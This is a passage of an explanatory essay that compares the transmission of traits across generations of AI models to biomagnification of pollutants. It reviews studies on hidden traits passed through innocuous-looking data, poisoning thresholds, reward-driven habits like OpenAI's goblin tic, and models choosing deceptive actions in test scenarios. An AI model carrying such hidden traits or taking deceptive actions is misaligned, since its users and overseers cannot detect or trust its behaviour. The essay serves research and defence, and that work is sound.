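Ecologists call a decline in a substance's concentration from food to eater *biodilution*. *Developing Methods for Assessing Trophic Magnification of Perfluoroalkyl Substances* notes that it can occur when an animal breaks the substance down faster than it absorbs it. A restarted student begins without the trait, so it has nothing to break down. The trait fades because the student acquires only part of it, which is closer to poor absorption in the gut.

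More training data increased how much of the trait passed on in both experiments, much as a larger daily meal raises an animal's BMF. A large enough meal can push the BMF well above 1, but in Roe and colleagues' experiments, more data generally raised the step factor only to about 1, as one would expect if the students were only copying.

A factor slightly below 1 also matters more in a lineage than in a food chain, because food chains are short. Kidd, Burkhard and colleagues (2018) write in *Practical advice for selecting or determining trophic magnification factors* that concentrations of magnifying chemicals peak at trophic level 4 in fresh water and level 5 in the sea. After the four steps from level 1 to level 5, a pollutant with a BMF of 0.90 would be at 66% of its starting concentration, and ordinary variation between animals could hide the decline. A lineage of models can continue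 for 20 steps, after which the same factor would leave a trait at 12% of its starting level.

The gap between the owl answers and the probe also has a rough parallel in ecology, where the choice of tissue can change the result. In *Contrasting trophic transfer patterns of cadmium and mercury*, Rohonczy, Chételat and colleagues (2024) measured cadmium and mercury in animals from Hudson Bay, Canada. The table gives average concentrations near one community, in micrograms per gram of dry tissue. The mussel mercury figure is for methylmercury, the form that magnifies and that makes up most of the mercury in seal muscle.

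| Sample | Cadmium | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mussels, whole | 6.67 | 0.030 |
| Ringed seals, muscle | 0.156 | 0.645 |
| Ringed seals, liver | 24.0 | 17.8 |

From mussels to seal muscle, mercury concentration rises about 21-fold while cadmium concentration falls to about a fortieth. But seal liver contains more than three times the cadmium concentration found in mussels, so testing only muscle would make cadmium levels in seals seem very low. A predator that eats the whole seal also takes in the cadmium in its liver. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that never mentions owls in any test could still pass a preference for owls to its students.

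## What makes a trait grow from one generation to the next?

Students that only copy an unselected sample of their teacher's output rarely show more of a trait than the teacher. Traits grew more reliably in experiments that combined copying with something else, usually a reward or a bias that the starting model already had.

### Preference training with the weights kept

In another part of their study, Roe and colleagues replaced copying with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers. To make the seed model, they took the chosen answers from 100 examples that displayed the trait and the rejected answers from the clean model. In every later round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones still came from the clean model. This imitates a company whose users always prefer its newest version.

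When training continued from one round to the next in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical style grew each round, and in some runs they became extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly increased. When each round restarted from the clean model, traits mostly stayed at the same level. The one exception combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decreased, but growth stopped after the second round.

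Growth under continued training occurred across a wide range of settings and was much less fragile than the rare growth under imitation. It was also harder to notice, because the earliest models scored about the same as the clean model. Later models mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

### Why preferences push and copying doesn't

Imitation gives a student a fixed target. Once its probabilities match its teacher's text, training has nothing left to correct, and imperfect copying usually leaves it short of the target. DPO instead lowers this quantity for each pair of answers:

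loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(chosen) ÷ P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of the round. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, converting zero to one half. At the start of a round, P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, however strong the trait has already become. Each round therefore begins by pushing the model away from the rejected answers again.

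The push in each round can grow with the trait, whereas a push of fixed size would add the same amount each round under continued training. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round moves the model by 40% of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Because the rejected answers come from the clean model, this gap equals the trait's strength in the latest model. Under continued training, the next model keeps that strength and adds 40%, so the step factor is 1.4. After a restart, it has only the 40%, so the step factor is 0.4. Over five rounds, a trait of 1 point grows to 5.4 points with continued training and shrinks to 0.01 points with restarts.

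The rule is only a rough guide. In one variant, both the chosen and the rejected answers came from recent models, with the rejected ones from one generation earlier. The rule predicts that each addition to the trait would then be 40% of the one before, so growth would soon stop. But the trait still grew reliably, which suggests that training can exaggerate small differences.

Keeping the weights wasn't enough for a trait to grow. Roe and colleagues found no clear case of growth when they trained one model repeatedly on its own documents, without preferences or restarts. In the chat experiments on hopelessness, the trait grew again in 16 of 30 repeats under continued training and in 20 of 30 after restarts. The reliable growth needed both a repeated push in one direction and weights that kept the effect of earlier pushes.

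No person judged the answers in this experiment. The latest model's answers were always the preferred ones, but real users might stop preferring a model that had become extreme. Roe and colleagues suggest flattery as a natural candidate for this kind of growth, since users may consistently prefer agreement, but they didn't include it in the four traits they tested with DPO.

### A bias score that doubled in five rounds

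Proskurina and colleagues found that a trait can grow without any judge. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies that the latest model had written. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one.

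The table shows the results after the fifth round, and its top row shows the starting point. The SoFA score measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement varies with the gendered group it names. The recognition gap measures, in percentage points, how unequally the model recognizes the professions of men and women. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and guessing would score 25%.

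| Training | SoFA score | Recognition gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only, one round | 0.509 | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Continued training, completed biographies | 1.020 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued training, new biographies | 0.714 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarts, completed biographies | 0.656 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarts, new biographies | 0.726 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The largest rise, from 0.509 to 1.020, is an average factor of about 1.15 per round. This isn't quite a step factor, because it ignores the clean baseline. If the baseline is the model's score before it saw any biographies, 0.425, the factor is about 1.48. The score rose by a fairly similar amount each round, between 0.07 and 0.14, which fits steady addition better than multiplication. In the earlier equation, steady addition would mean that m is close to 1 and c, the supply of new bias, is constant.

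In this lineage, the gender gap in recognition grew a great deal for some professions. The model initially recognized female nurses more often than male nurses by 9 percentage points, and after five rounds the gap was 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favor of men grew from 21 points to 49.

Continued training increased bias more than restarts did, but only when the model completed real biographies. When it wrote new ones, the lineage with restarts ended with slightly more bias on the SoFA score and considerably more on the recognition gap. By then, the model under continued training scored no better than chance on MMLU and may have been too damaged to apply a stereotype consistently.

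The way the model generated text probably contributed to the growth. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. Suppose a model would write "she" for a nurse 75% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.9, it would do so 77% of the time, and if each student copied its teacher's output perfectly, the figure would reach 87% after five generations. The researchers didn't compare temperatures in their bias experiments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

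### Did the bias come before a general decline?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines and could therefore serve as an early warning. The first round of training on completed biographies supports this. The SoFA score rose to 0.649 under continued training and 0.661 after a restart, while MMLU hardly changed. But the warning would have come only shortly before the decline, since MMLU had fallen to 35.5% by the third round of continued training.

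Repeated training on biographies caused most of that decline, whether or not the text was synthetic. A control model that trained only on the human biographies scored 34.6% on MMLU after five rounds, while the model that continued training on completed biographies scored 33.8% after the same total number of rounds. But the synthetic text seems to have caused the extra bias, because the control's recognition gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points. The researchers give no SoFA scores for the control.

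They also point to perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is for a model. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the lineage with the largest rise in bias, which would normally indicate a better model. But they measured it on each round's training text, and text written by a model is often more predictable than human writing. Perplexity measured this way can therefore improve while the model gets worse at other tasks.

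### Political slant in GPT-2

The same problem with perplexity appeared in an older experiment. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its own continuations of news articles for ten generations. Perplexity fell in two of the three versions, even though the text was largely incoherent by the tenth generation.

The researchers started with 1,518 articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. They divided the articles into short blocks and had the model continue each one. A classifier then labelled the slant of the model's text. Before any fine-tuning, it labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and only about 5% as left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5% in the main version, and the share rose further over later generations.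 The later figures are less reliable because they had trained the classifier on real news, not on incoherent text.

A simulation without a language model isolates one possible cause. The researchers repeatedly fitted a curve to numbers between 0 and 1. The real data averaged 0.5, but the curve from "pretraining" averaged 0.6. In each round, they gave more weight to data points that the previous curve had made more probable. The average drifted towards 0.6 and the curve grew narrower. If the weights are the heights of the previous curve, the averages over the first three rounds are 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591. Without the weights, the average did not drift. A model whose existing tendencies affect what it learns could become more biased in the same way, even if its first training data were balanced.

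The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported that both the political drift and the decline in quality stopped when researchers either kept 10% of the real articles in every round or kept all earlier training data. But the published version, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that bias keeps growing even when model collapse is mitigated. The published finding is the one to rely on, and the first version gave a reason to expect it. Both remedies depended on balanced articles, and the researchers warned that the remedies might fail if the original data were biased.

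### The pull of the starting model

Iterated learning is a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Griffiths and Kalish proved its central result in 2007. If learners use Bayes' rule to combine what they see with their prior expectations, and each produces the data for the next, the chain converges to those expectations, whatever the first teacher did. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes the information in such a chain as coming to "mirror the minds of the learners".

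Suppose learners choose between two habits, A and B, and initially give A a probability of 80%. Each learner sees one example from a teacher, which has a 75% chance of pointing to the teacher's own habit. The learner updates the probabilities, adopts a habit at random with those probabilities, and teaches the next learner. An example that points to A raises A's probability to 92%, while one that points to B lowers it only to 57%. If the first teacher has habit B, the first learner has a 66% chance of adopting A. That chance rises to 78% for the second learner and levels off at the initial 80% from the third onward.

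With m at 0.18 and c at 66 points, the steady-level formula, c ÷ (1 − m), gives about 80%. The first teacher's habit fades quickly, and each generation of learners adds its own preference again. If learners see more examples, m moves closer to 1 and the change takes longer.

A chain like this converges to the prior without exceeding it, but it can exceed the prior if learners always adopt the likelier habit, just as always choosing the likeliest label exaggerated the share of nurses. Even after an example that points to B, habit A is still more likely, at 57%, so every learner would adopt it.

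Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that self-training amplifies a language model's starting biases. They treated those biases as the prior and assumed that a model learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Their experiment on a bias in answer length used preference training, so it doesn't show that imitation alone would amplify the bias.

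*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* provides a better test of imitation because every generation restarted from the same base model. Over ten generations, regular word forms increasingly replaced irregular ones in English, German and Turkish. The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. On this measure, lineages that began with ordinary text ended at 0.31, and those that began with artificially regular text ended at 0.33. We would expect such similar results if the base model's own tendencies determined them.

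A trait that grows this way is more like a substance an animal's own body makes than a pollutant in its food, so there is no contaminated ancestor model to remove.

### One judge or several

Selection can increase a trait even if the starting model has no bias towards it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a model trains only on outputs selected by one fixed preference, the average reward rises to its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. The model ends up producing only the outputs that the preference ranks highest.

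Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, examined what happens when two groups with different preferences take turns selecting. With many candidates to choose from, an answer's share of the output changes in each round by

new share = old share × [q × e<sup>r₁</sup> ÷ Z₁ + (1 − q) × e<sup>r₂</sup> ÷ Z₂]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores the two groups give the answer, and q is the fraction of selections the first group makes. Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e<sup>r₁</sup> and e<sup>r₂</sup> over the model's current output. An answer becomes more common when the term in brackets is above 1.

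The averages keep either style from taking over. Suppose the first group likes flattery and the second likes bluntness. As flattering answers become common, the average answer pleases the first group more, so Z₁ rises and flattery gains less from each selection. Blunt answers become rare, so they gain more when the second group selects.

If the flattery group makes 70% of the selections and neither group ever picks the other's style, the output settles at 70% flattery. If there are only two styles and each group gives the other's style a tenth of the weight it gives its own, flattery settles at 74%. But a very small group's preferred style can still disappear. With the same weights, flattery reaches 100% if the group that prefers bluntness makes only 5% of the selections.

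This works only if the two groups select separately. If a developer averages the groups' ratings into one score, selection again follows a single fixed preference, and the theory predicts that one style will take over. The theory also assumes that each new model copies the selected outputs perfectly.

Selection can also preserve a property that would otherwise decline. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* compared training on all of the text, a random 70% of it, and the 70% that another model had scored as most useful for tasks such as answering questions. Consistency between meaning and structure lasted only in lineages trained on the most useful text. The random selection was the same size, so the smaller dataset can't explain the difference.

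### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made these mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI traced this to reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. One of the scores was designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that score tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin"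 than for other outputs on the same problem.

The company applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. This spread happened within one model rather than from teacher to student, so it is more like a chemical moving from one tissue to another than like a predator eating contaminated prey.

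Reusing model outputs as training data could have spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the tic, some of those outputs become fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the tic more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

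GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. Reused data may explain the increase, but the reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the creature examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the data added. There is strong evidence that the reward started the habit, but only circumstantial evidence that data reuse increased it.

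OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often afterward. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without it.

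## What changes when models learn from people and from many other models?

Chains in which each model has exactly one teacher exist mostly in laboratories. Web text comes from many people and many companies' models, so a model trained on it receives any one model's traits mixed with those from all the other sources.

### What mixing dilutes

In the equation for an animal's biomagnification factor (BMF), D is the concentration in its diet. If the animal eats several kinds of prey, D is the average concentration in the prey, weighted by how much of each it eats. A Green Bay predator that ate one part alewives (3.4 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products) to nine parts crustaceans (0.41 ppm) would have a diet of about 0.71 ppm. But if all its prey contained 3.4 ppm, its diet would also contain 3.4 ppm, no matter how many kinds of prey it ate.

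In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) derived a similar rule for simple statistical models that learn from one another. With enough data, each new model is roughly the average of its sources, weighted by each source's share of the training data, plus some random error.

Suppose ten models supply equal amounts of text, all ten successors train on the pooled text, and copying is perfect. The table shows the strength of a trait, in points above the clean baseline, when one model starts with it at 20 points and when all ten do. "Half human" means clean human writing makes up half of the training data.

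| Generation | One carrier, no human text | One carrier, half human | Ten carriers, no human text | Ten carriers, half human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 in one model | 20 in one model | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 2.5 |

With one carrier and no human text, the trait immediately drops to 2 points and stays there, but all ten models now have it. The average across the ten models was 2 points from the start, so mixing spread the trait without removing any of it. Only clean human text removes it, at the same rate whether one model started with the trait or all ten did. A trait hidden in data such as numbers would probably fade faster, because it rarely passes between model families.

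Models from different companies share habits, partly because their training data overlap. Many developers have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tracked some of these habits on web pages published since the launch of ChatGPT. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

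Cheerfulness may be another habit that models share. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 on websites that a detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted, and 0.34 on other sites. Some of that gap could arise because people use AI more for cheerful kinds of pages, such as advertising. But a student model trained on those pages learns from cheerful text either way, and adding text from more AI models would not dilute the cheerfulness.

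### How much of the web do models write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the newest estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

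Detectors make many mistakes, so the researchers estimated the error rates and corrected for them. Any flagged page from before 2022 was almost certainly a false alarm. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of such pages in English, and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To estimate how much AI text the detectors missed, they used text of known origin. This estimate is weakest for languages other than English, where the main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a test set written by models from around 2023.

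After these corrections, the 95% interval is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it assumes the statistical model is right. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew used the same main detector on English pages from July 2026 and reported 10%, whereas Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. This threefold gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval. Pew didn't correct its figure for missed text. It also set the detector more strictly, since it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and a stricter setting usually misses more. The two groups also counted different pages, because Visokay and colleagues left out those with fewer than 500 characters of text.

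New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. Dolezal and colleagues took monthly samples of newly archived English pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each page through an AI-text detector. By May 2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center also found 35%, but for all pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The two figures cover different periods, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

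These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a model's training data, because developers filter web pages and use some sources more heavily than others. Visokay and colleagues estimated 27.5% for the least connected websites, 11.6% for the few hundred most connected, and about 6% for American university and government domains. A developer that favours well-connected or institutional sites would therefore take in much less AI text than one that uses the whole crawl.

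### Two models that train on each other's output

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested what happens when models train on a shared pool of text. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on the same collection of books. Then, in each of 15 rounds, each model completed prompts from its own subject, the researchers pooled the completions, and both models trained on a mixture of the pool and their original data.

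The table shows each model's prediction loss on both subjects, where lower is better. The last three columns give the loss after 15 rounds, for different shares of model-written text.

| Model and test | Start | No model text | Half model text | All model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
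| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half of the training text was written by models, each model got better at the other's subject and barely worse at its own, although neither saw the other's original data. When all of the training text was written by models, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics.

The models' answers also became more alike. The researchers converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the similarity between lists, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training text came from models, but fell to 0.70 when none did. On passages from the shared books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with half model text and to 0.59 with none. Most of that increase therefore came from training on the same books, which shows that shared human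 data can make models more alike even when they don't train on each other's output.

Vu and colleagues didn't test an unwanted trait, but one could presumably pass between models as the mathematics did. Their models were small, with 350 million to 3 billion weights, and they trained at most three together. Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text, but they found no reliable link between AI text and similarity of style. A correlation across months can't show that AI text caused the change, because the web was also changing in other ways.

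### An early condition for stability

In 2022, Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on added bias. Their proof assumes what they call consistent calibration, which means that each model's bias exceeds that of its training data by no more than a fixed amount, whatever mixture of human and model labels the data contain.

If models write 35% of new text, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated for websites, people write the other 65%, and a tendency can rise in total by at most the fixed amount that each round of training adds, divided by 0.65. If each round adds 2 points, the limit is about 3 points. If models write 80% of new text, the limit is 10 points. The proof doesn't fit the web well, because it covers models that label examples supplied from outside, such as photographs, and assumes that people's labels don't change in response to the models.

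The condition held in some of their experiments and failed in others. A loop of image classifiers stayed stable, but gender bias grew considerably in a system that described who was doing what in photographs. Toxicity and repetition also grew in text generation, much more with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, than with random sampling. Choosing the most likely output exaggerates whatever is already common, as in the example of doctors and nurses.

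### Model collapse loses things at random

Mixing and human data also matter for model collapse, a different problem from the growth of a trait. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. A model first loses rare content, and later its output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

The simplest cause of lost variety is the limited size of each sample. Suppose 1% of a model's documents mention a rare bird, and the next model trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the bird is 37%. If none does, a model that copies its data exactly will never mention it, and neither will its successors. In a long enough chain of such models without new data, only one kind of output remains.

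Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of one kind of output replacing all the others equals its original share. A habit found in 1% of outputs therefore has a 1% chance of taking over completely and a 99% chance of vanishing. Its expected share stays at 1% in every generation, so this random loss favours no trait on average. Selection for the habit would raise its expected share. Researchers can tell the two processes apart by running many lineages from the same start. If the same trait grows in most of them, selection is favouring it, whereas under random loss different traits would take over in different runs.

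Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its predecessor, and its perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from an initial 34. They generated the text with beam search, which favours probable text, so some of the damage may have come from that bias as well as from chance. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

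### What keeping the human data achieves

The usual remedy for model collapse is to keep the old data and add model-written text to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that collapse doesn't occur if the data accumulate this way.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates one number by averaging its training data, and each new dataset adds one unit of random error (measured as variance). If every dataset replaces the last, the errors add up, and the tenth model has ten units. If the datasets accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the pile. Its error then moves the average by a tenth as much, which adds a hundredth of a unit of variance. The total is

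1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Even after endless rounds, the variance is at most 64% higher than with the original human data alone.

Keeping old data protects less well against a trait than against collapse, because random errors partly cancel and a steady push does not. Suppose each round of training makes the model 1 point more flattering than its data. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the tenth model is 10 points above the human baseline. If each model trains on the original human data and the output of all earlier models, in equal amounts, the tenth is at 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points, and the hundredth is at 5.2. The growth is slow but has no limit unless new human data keep arriving. A developer could prevent collapse by keeping its old data and still see a trait build up.

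Recent theory deals with the more realistic case in which human and model text both keep arriving. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* contains a proof that models still converge to the true distribution, with an error after t rounds of at most roughly

t<sup>−min(p, α)</sup>

where α is the human share of each round's new data and p describes how fast the model would learn from clean data. If p is 0.5, halving the error on clean data takes four times as many rounds. With a human share of 10%, the guaranteed rate is so much slower that halving the error could take 1,024 times as many. If the human data are biased at first but improve, the speed of that improvement becomes a third possible bottleneck. Even if people correct their own writing quickly, a small human share can delay the correction in models.

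In practice, 10% human data worked better than this worst case suggests. The same researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights for 50 rounds. The variety of its output collapsed when it trained only on model text, but with 10% human text, variety largely held up and predictions of real text kept improving. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that, under some conditions, models can recover the true distribution even if the human share shrinks over time, provided the sample sizes are suitable.

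*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less optimistic proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. In the optimistic proofs, the source of the synthetic text can also improve from round to round, whereas a source that stays equally flawed would keep adding the same errors.

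### Who learns from whom

A constant supply of human text may not protect a model if one of its other sources is deteriorating. Wu and colleagues drew models and data sources as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. They defined a model as collapsing if its error grows without limit compared with the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

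In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from human data and from one of the three. The three collapse because no real information reaches them. The fourth collapses too, even if 99% of its data is human, because 1% of an error that grows without limit also grows without limit. Similarly, an animal that eats very little from a polluted site is still at risk if the pollution there never stops rising.

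A model can also train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as all the text traces back to stable sources, which can be human data or a model that nobody updates any more. But a stable source can still have an unwanted trait. If the source is a fixed model, it will supply that trait at the same strength for as long as other models train on its output.

These results describe what happens after unlimited rounds, mostly in models much simpler than chatbots. In practice, a developer who could tell which text came from a source would probably stop using that source long before its errors became extreme.

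### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Human data can carry the contaminant too. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but it has appeared in published papers and in the output of several language models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitized them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

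The phrase then turned up in two papers by Iranian scientists, in 2017 and 2019. The likely cause is a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

The researchers tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

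Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about different models' training data and inferred that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl. It is also uncertain how the phrase got from models into papers. It became more frequent in the 2020s, which fits with authors using chatbots, but some authors may have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation mistake. The test used text from the papers where the error began, so it shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would write it unprompted.

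The case is also weak evidence that a trait passed from one model to the next. Each new model may have learned the phrase directly from the same old pages, much as polluted sediment can contaminate each new generation of fish. Since 2025, models could also have learned it from news articles about the mistake. Distinguishing these routes would require searching the training data, which OpenAI and many other developers don't describe in detail.

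## Which contaminants can be filtered out of training data?

A developer can search every document in a training set, remove some and train on the rest, whereas a fish can't check its prey for DDD before eating it. This is probably the most important difference between a lineage of models and a food chain. How much filtering helps depends on how easy the contaminant is to detect in the documents.

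| Contaminant | Example | How to find it | Likely effect of filtering on the step factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | "Goblin" in metaphors | Search for the word | Falls close to zero |
| Recognizable content | Flattering answers | Have a classifier read each document | Falls by roughly the share it catches |
| A skew across many documents | Nurses who are nearly always women | Count across the whole dataset | Falls only if someone counts that feature |
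| A signal with no visible content | A preference for owls carried by numbers | Test the data against a model's probabilities | A filter that reads the content may change nothing |

In the equation for the step factor, a filter changes the share of the trait's signal that reaches the student. If a lineage has a step factor of 0.9 and a new filter removes 90% of the signal, the factor drops to 0.09. A trait at 10 points then falls to 0.9 points in the next generation instead of 9. With one point of fresh contamination per generation, the trait settles at 1.1 points instead of 10.

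This assumes that the student's trait shrinks in proportion to the signal, which isn't always true. In experiments with GPT-2, *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that a student's good behaviour broke down abruptly once the share of poisoned data passed a threshold. In such cases, removing 90% of the signal could eliminate the trait, or barely reduce it if the remainder is still above the threshold.

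### Removing words and topics

A list of words is the simplest filter, and OpenAI used one to remove examples containing creature words. A word list works only if the trait always appears with those words. To remove a whole topic, developers need a longer list and often a classifier.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the paper. These documents made up 8.4% of those in the main stage of training.

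The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of the unwanted biology in which they rated each possible answer separately. Their scores on general tests didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so filtering training data doesn't stop a model from picking up the material from a prompt.

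A similar filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. They chose a filter setting that caused no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

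Some unwanted material sits inside otherwise useful documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which learned some French because a few of its English training documents quoted French phrases. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the relevant tokens. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

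Hiding tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. On medical text, their largest model trained with hidden tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, up to the largest size tested, 1.8 billion weights. A developer could presumably treat flattery the same way, hiding one fawning sentence and keeping the rest of a good answer.

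### Removing a tendency

These experiments removed knowledge, but most of the traits in this comparison are tendencies, which a model may pick up from many kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data.

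They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a well-behaved action and a harmful or deceptive one. The filter cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 31% on questions based on articles, and from 40% to 22% on questions based on textbooks. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model was close to chance on the article questions.

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. When Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered but added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, bad choices fell to 9% on the first set and 6% on the second. The additions made up only about 1% of the training text. The researchers had written them to match the article questions but not the textbook ones, so the improvement on the second set is more impressive. In the equation, adding good examples belongs with corrective training, although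 it happens much earlier.

### Skews that no single document shows

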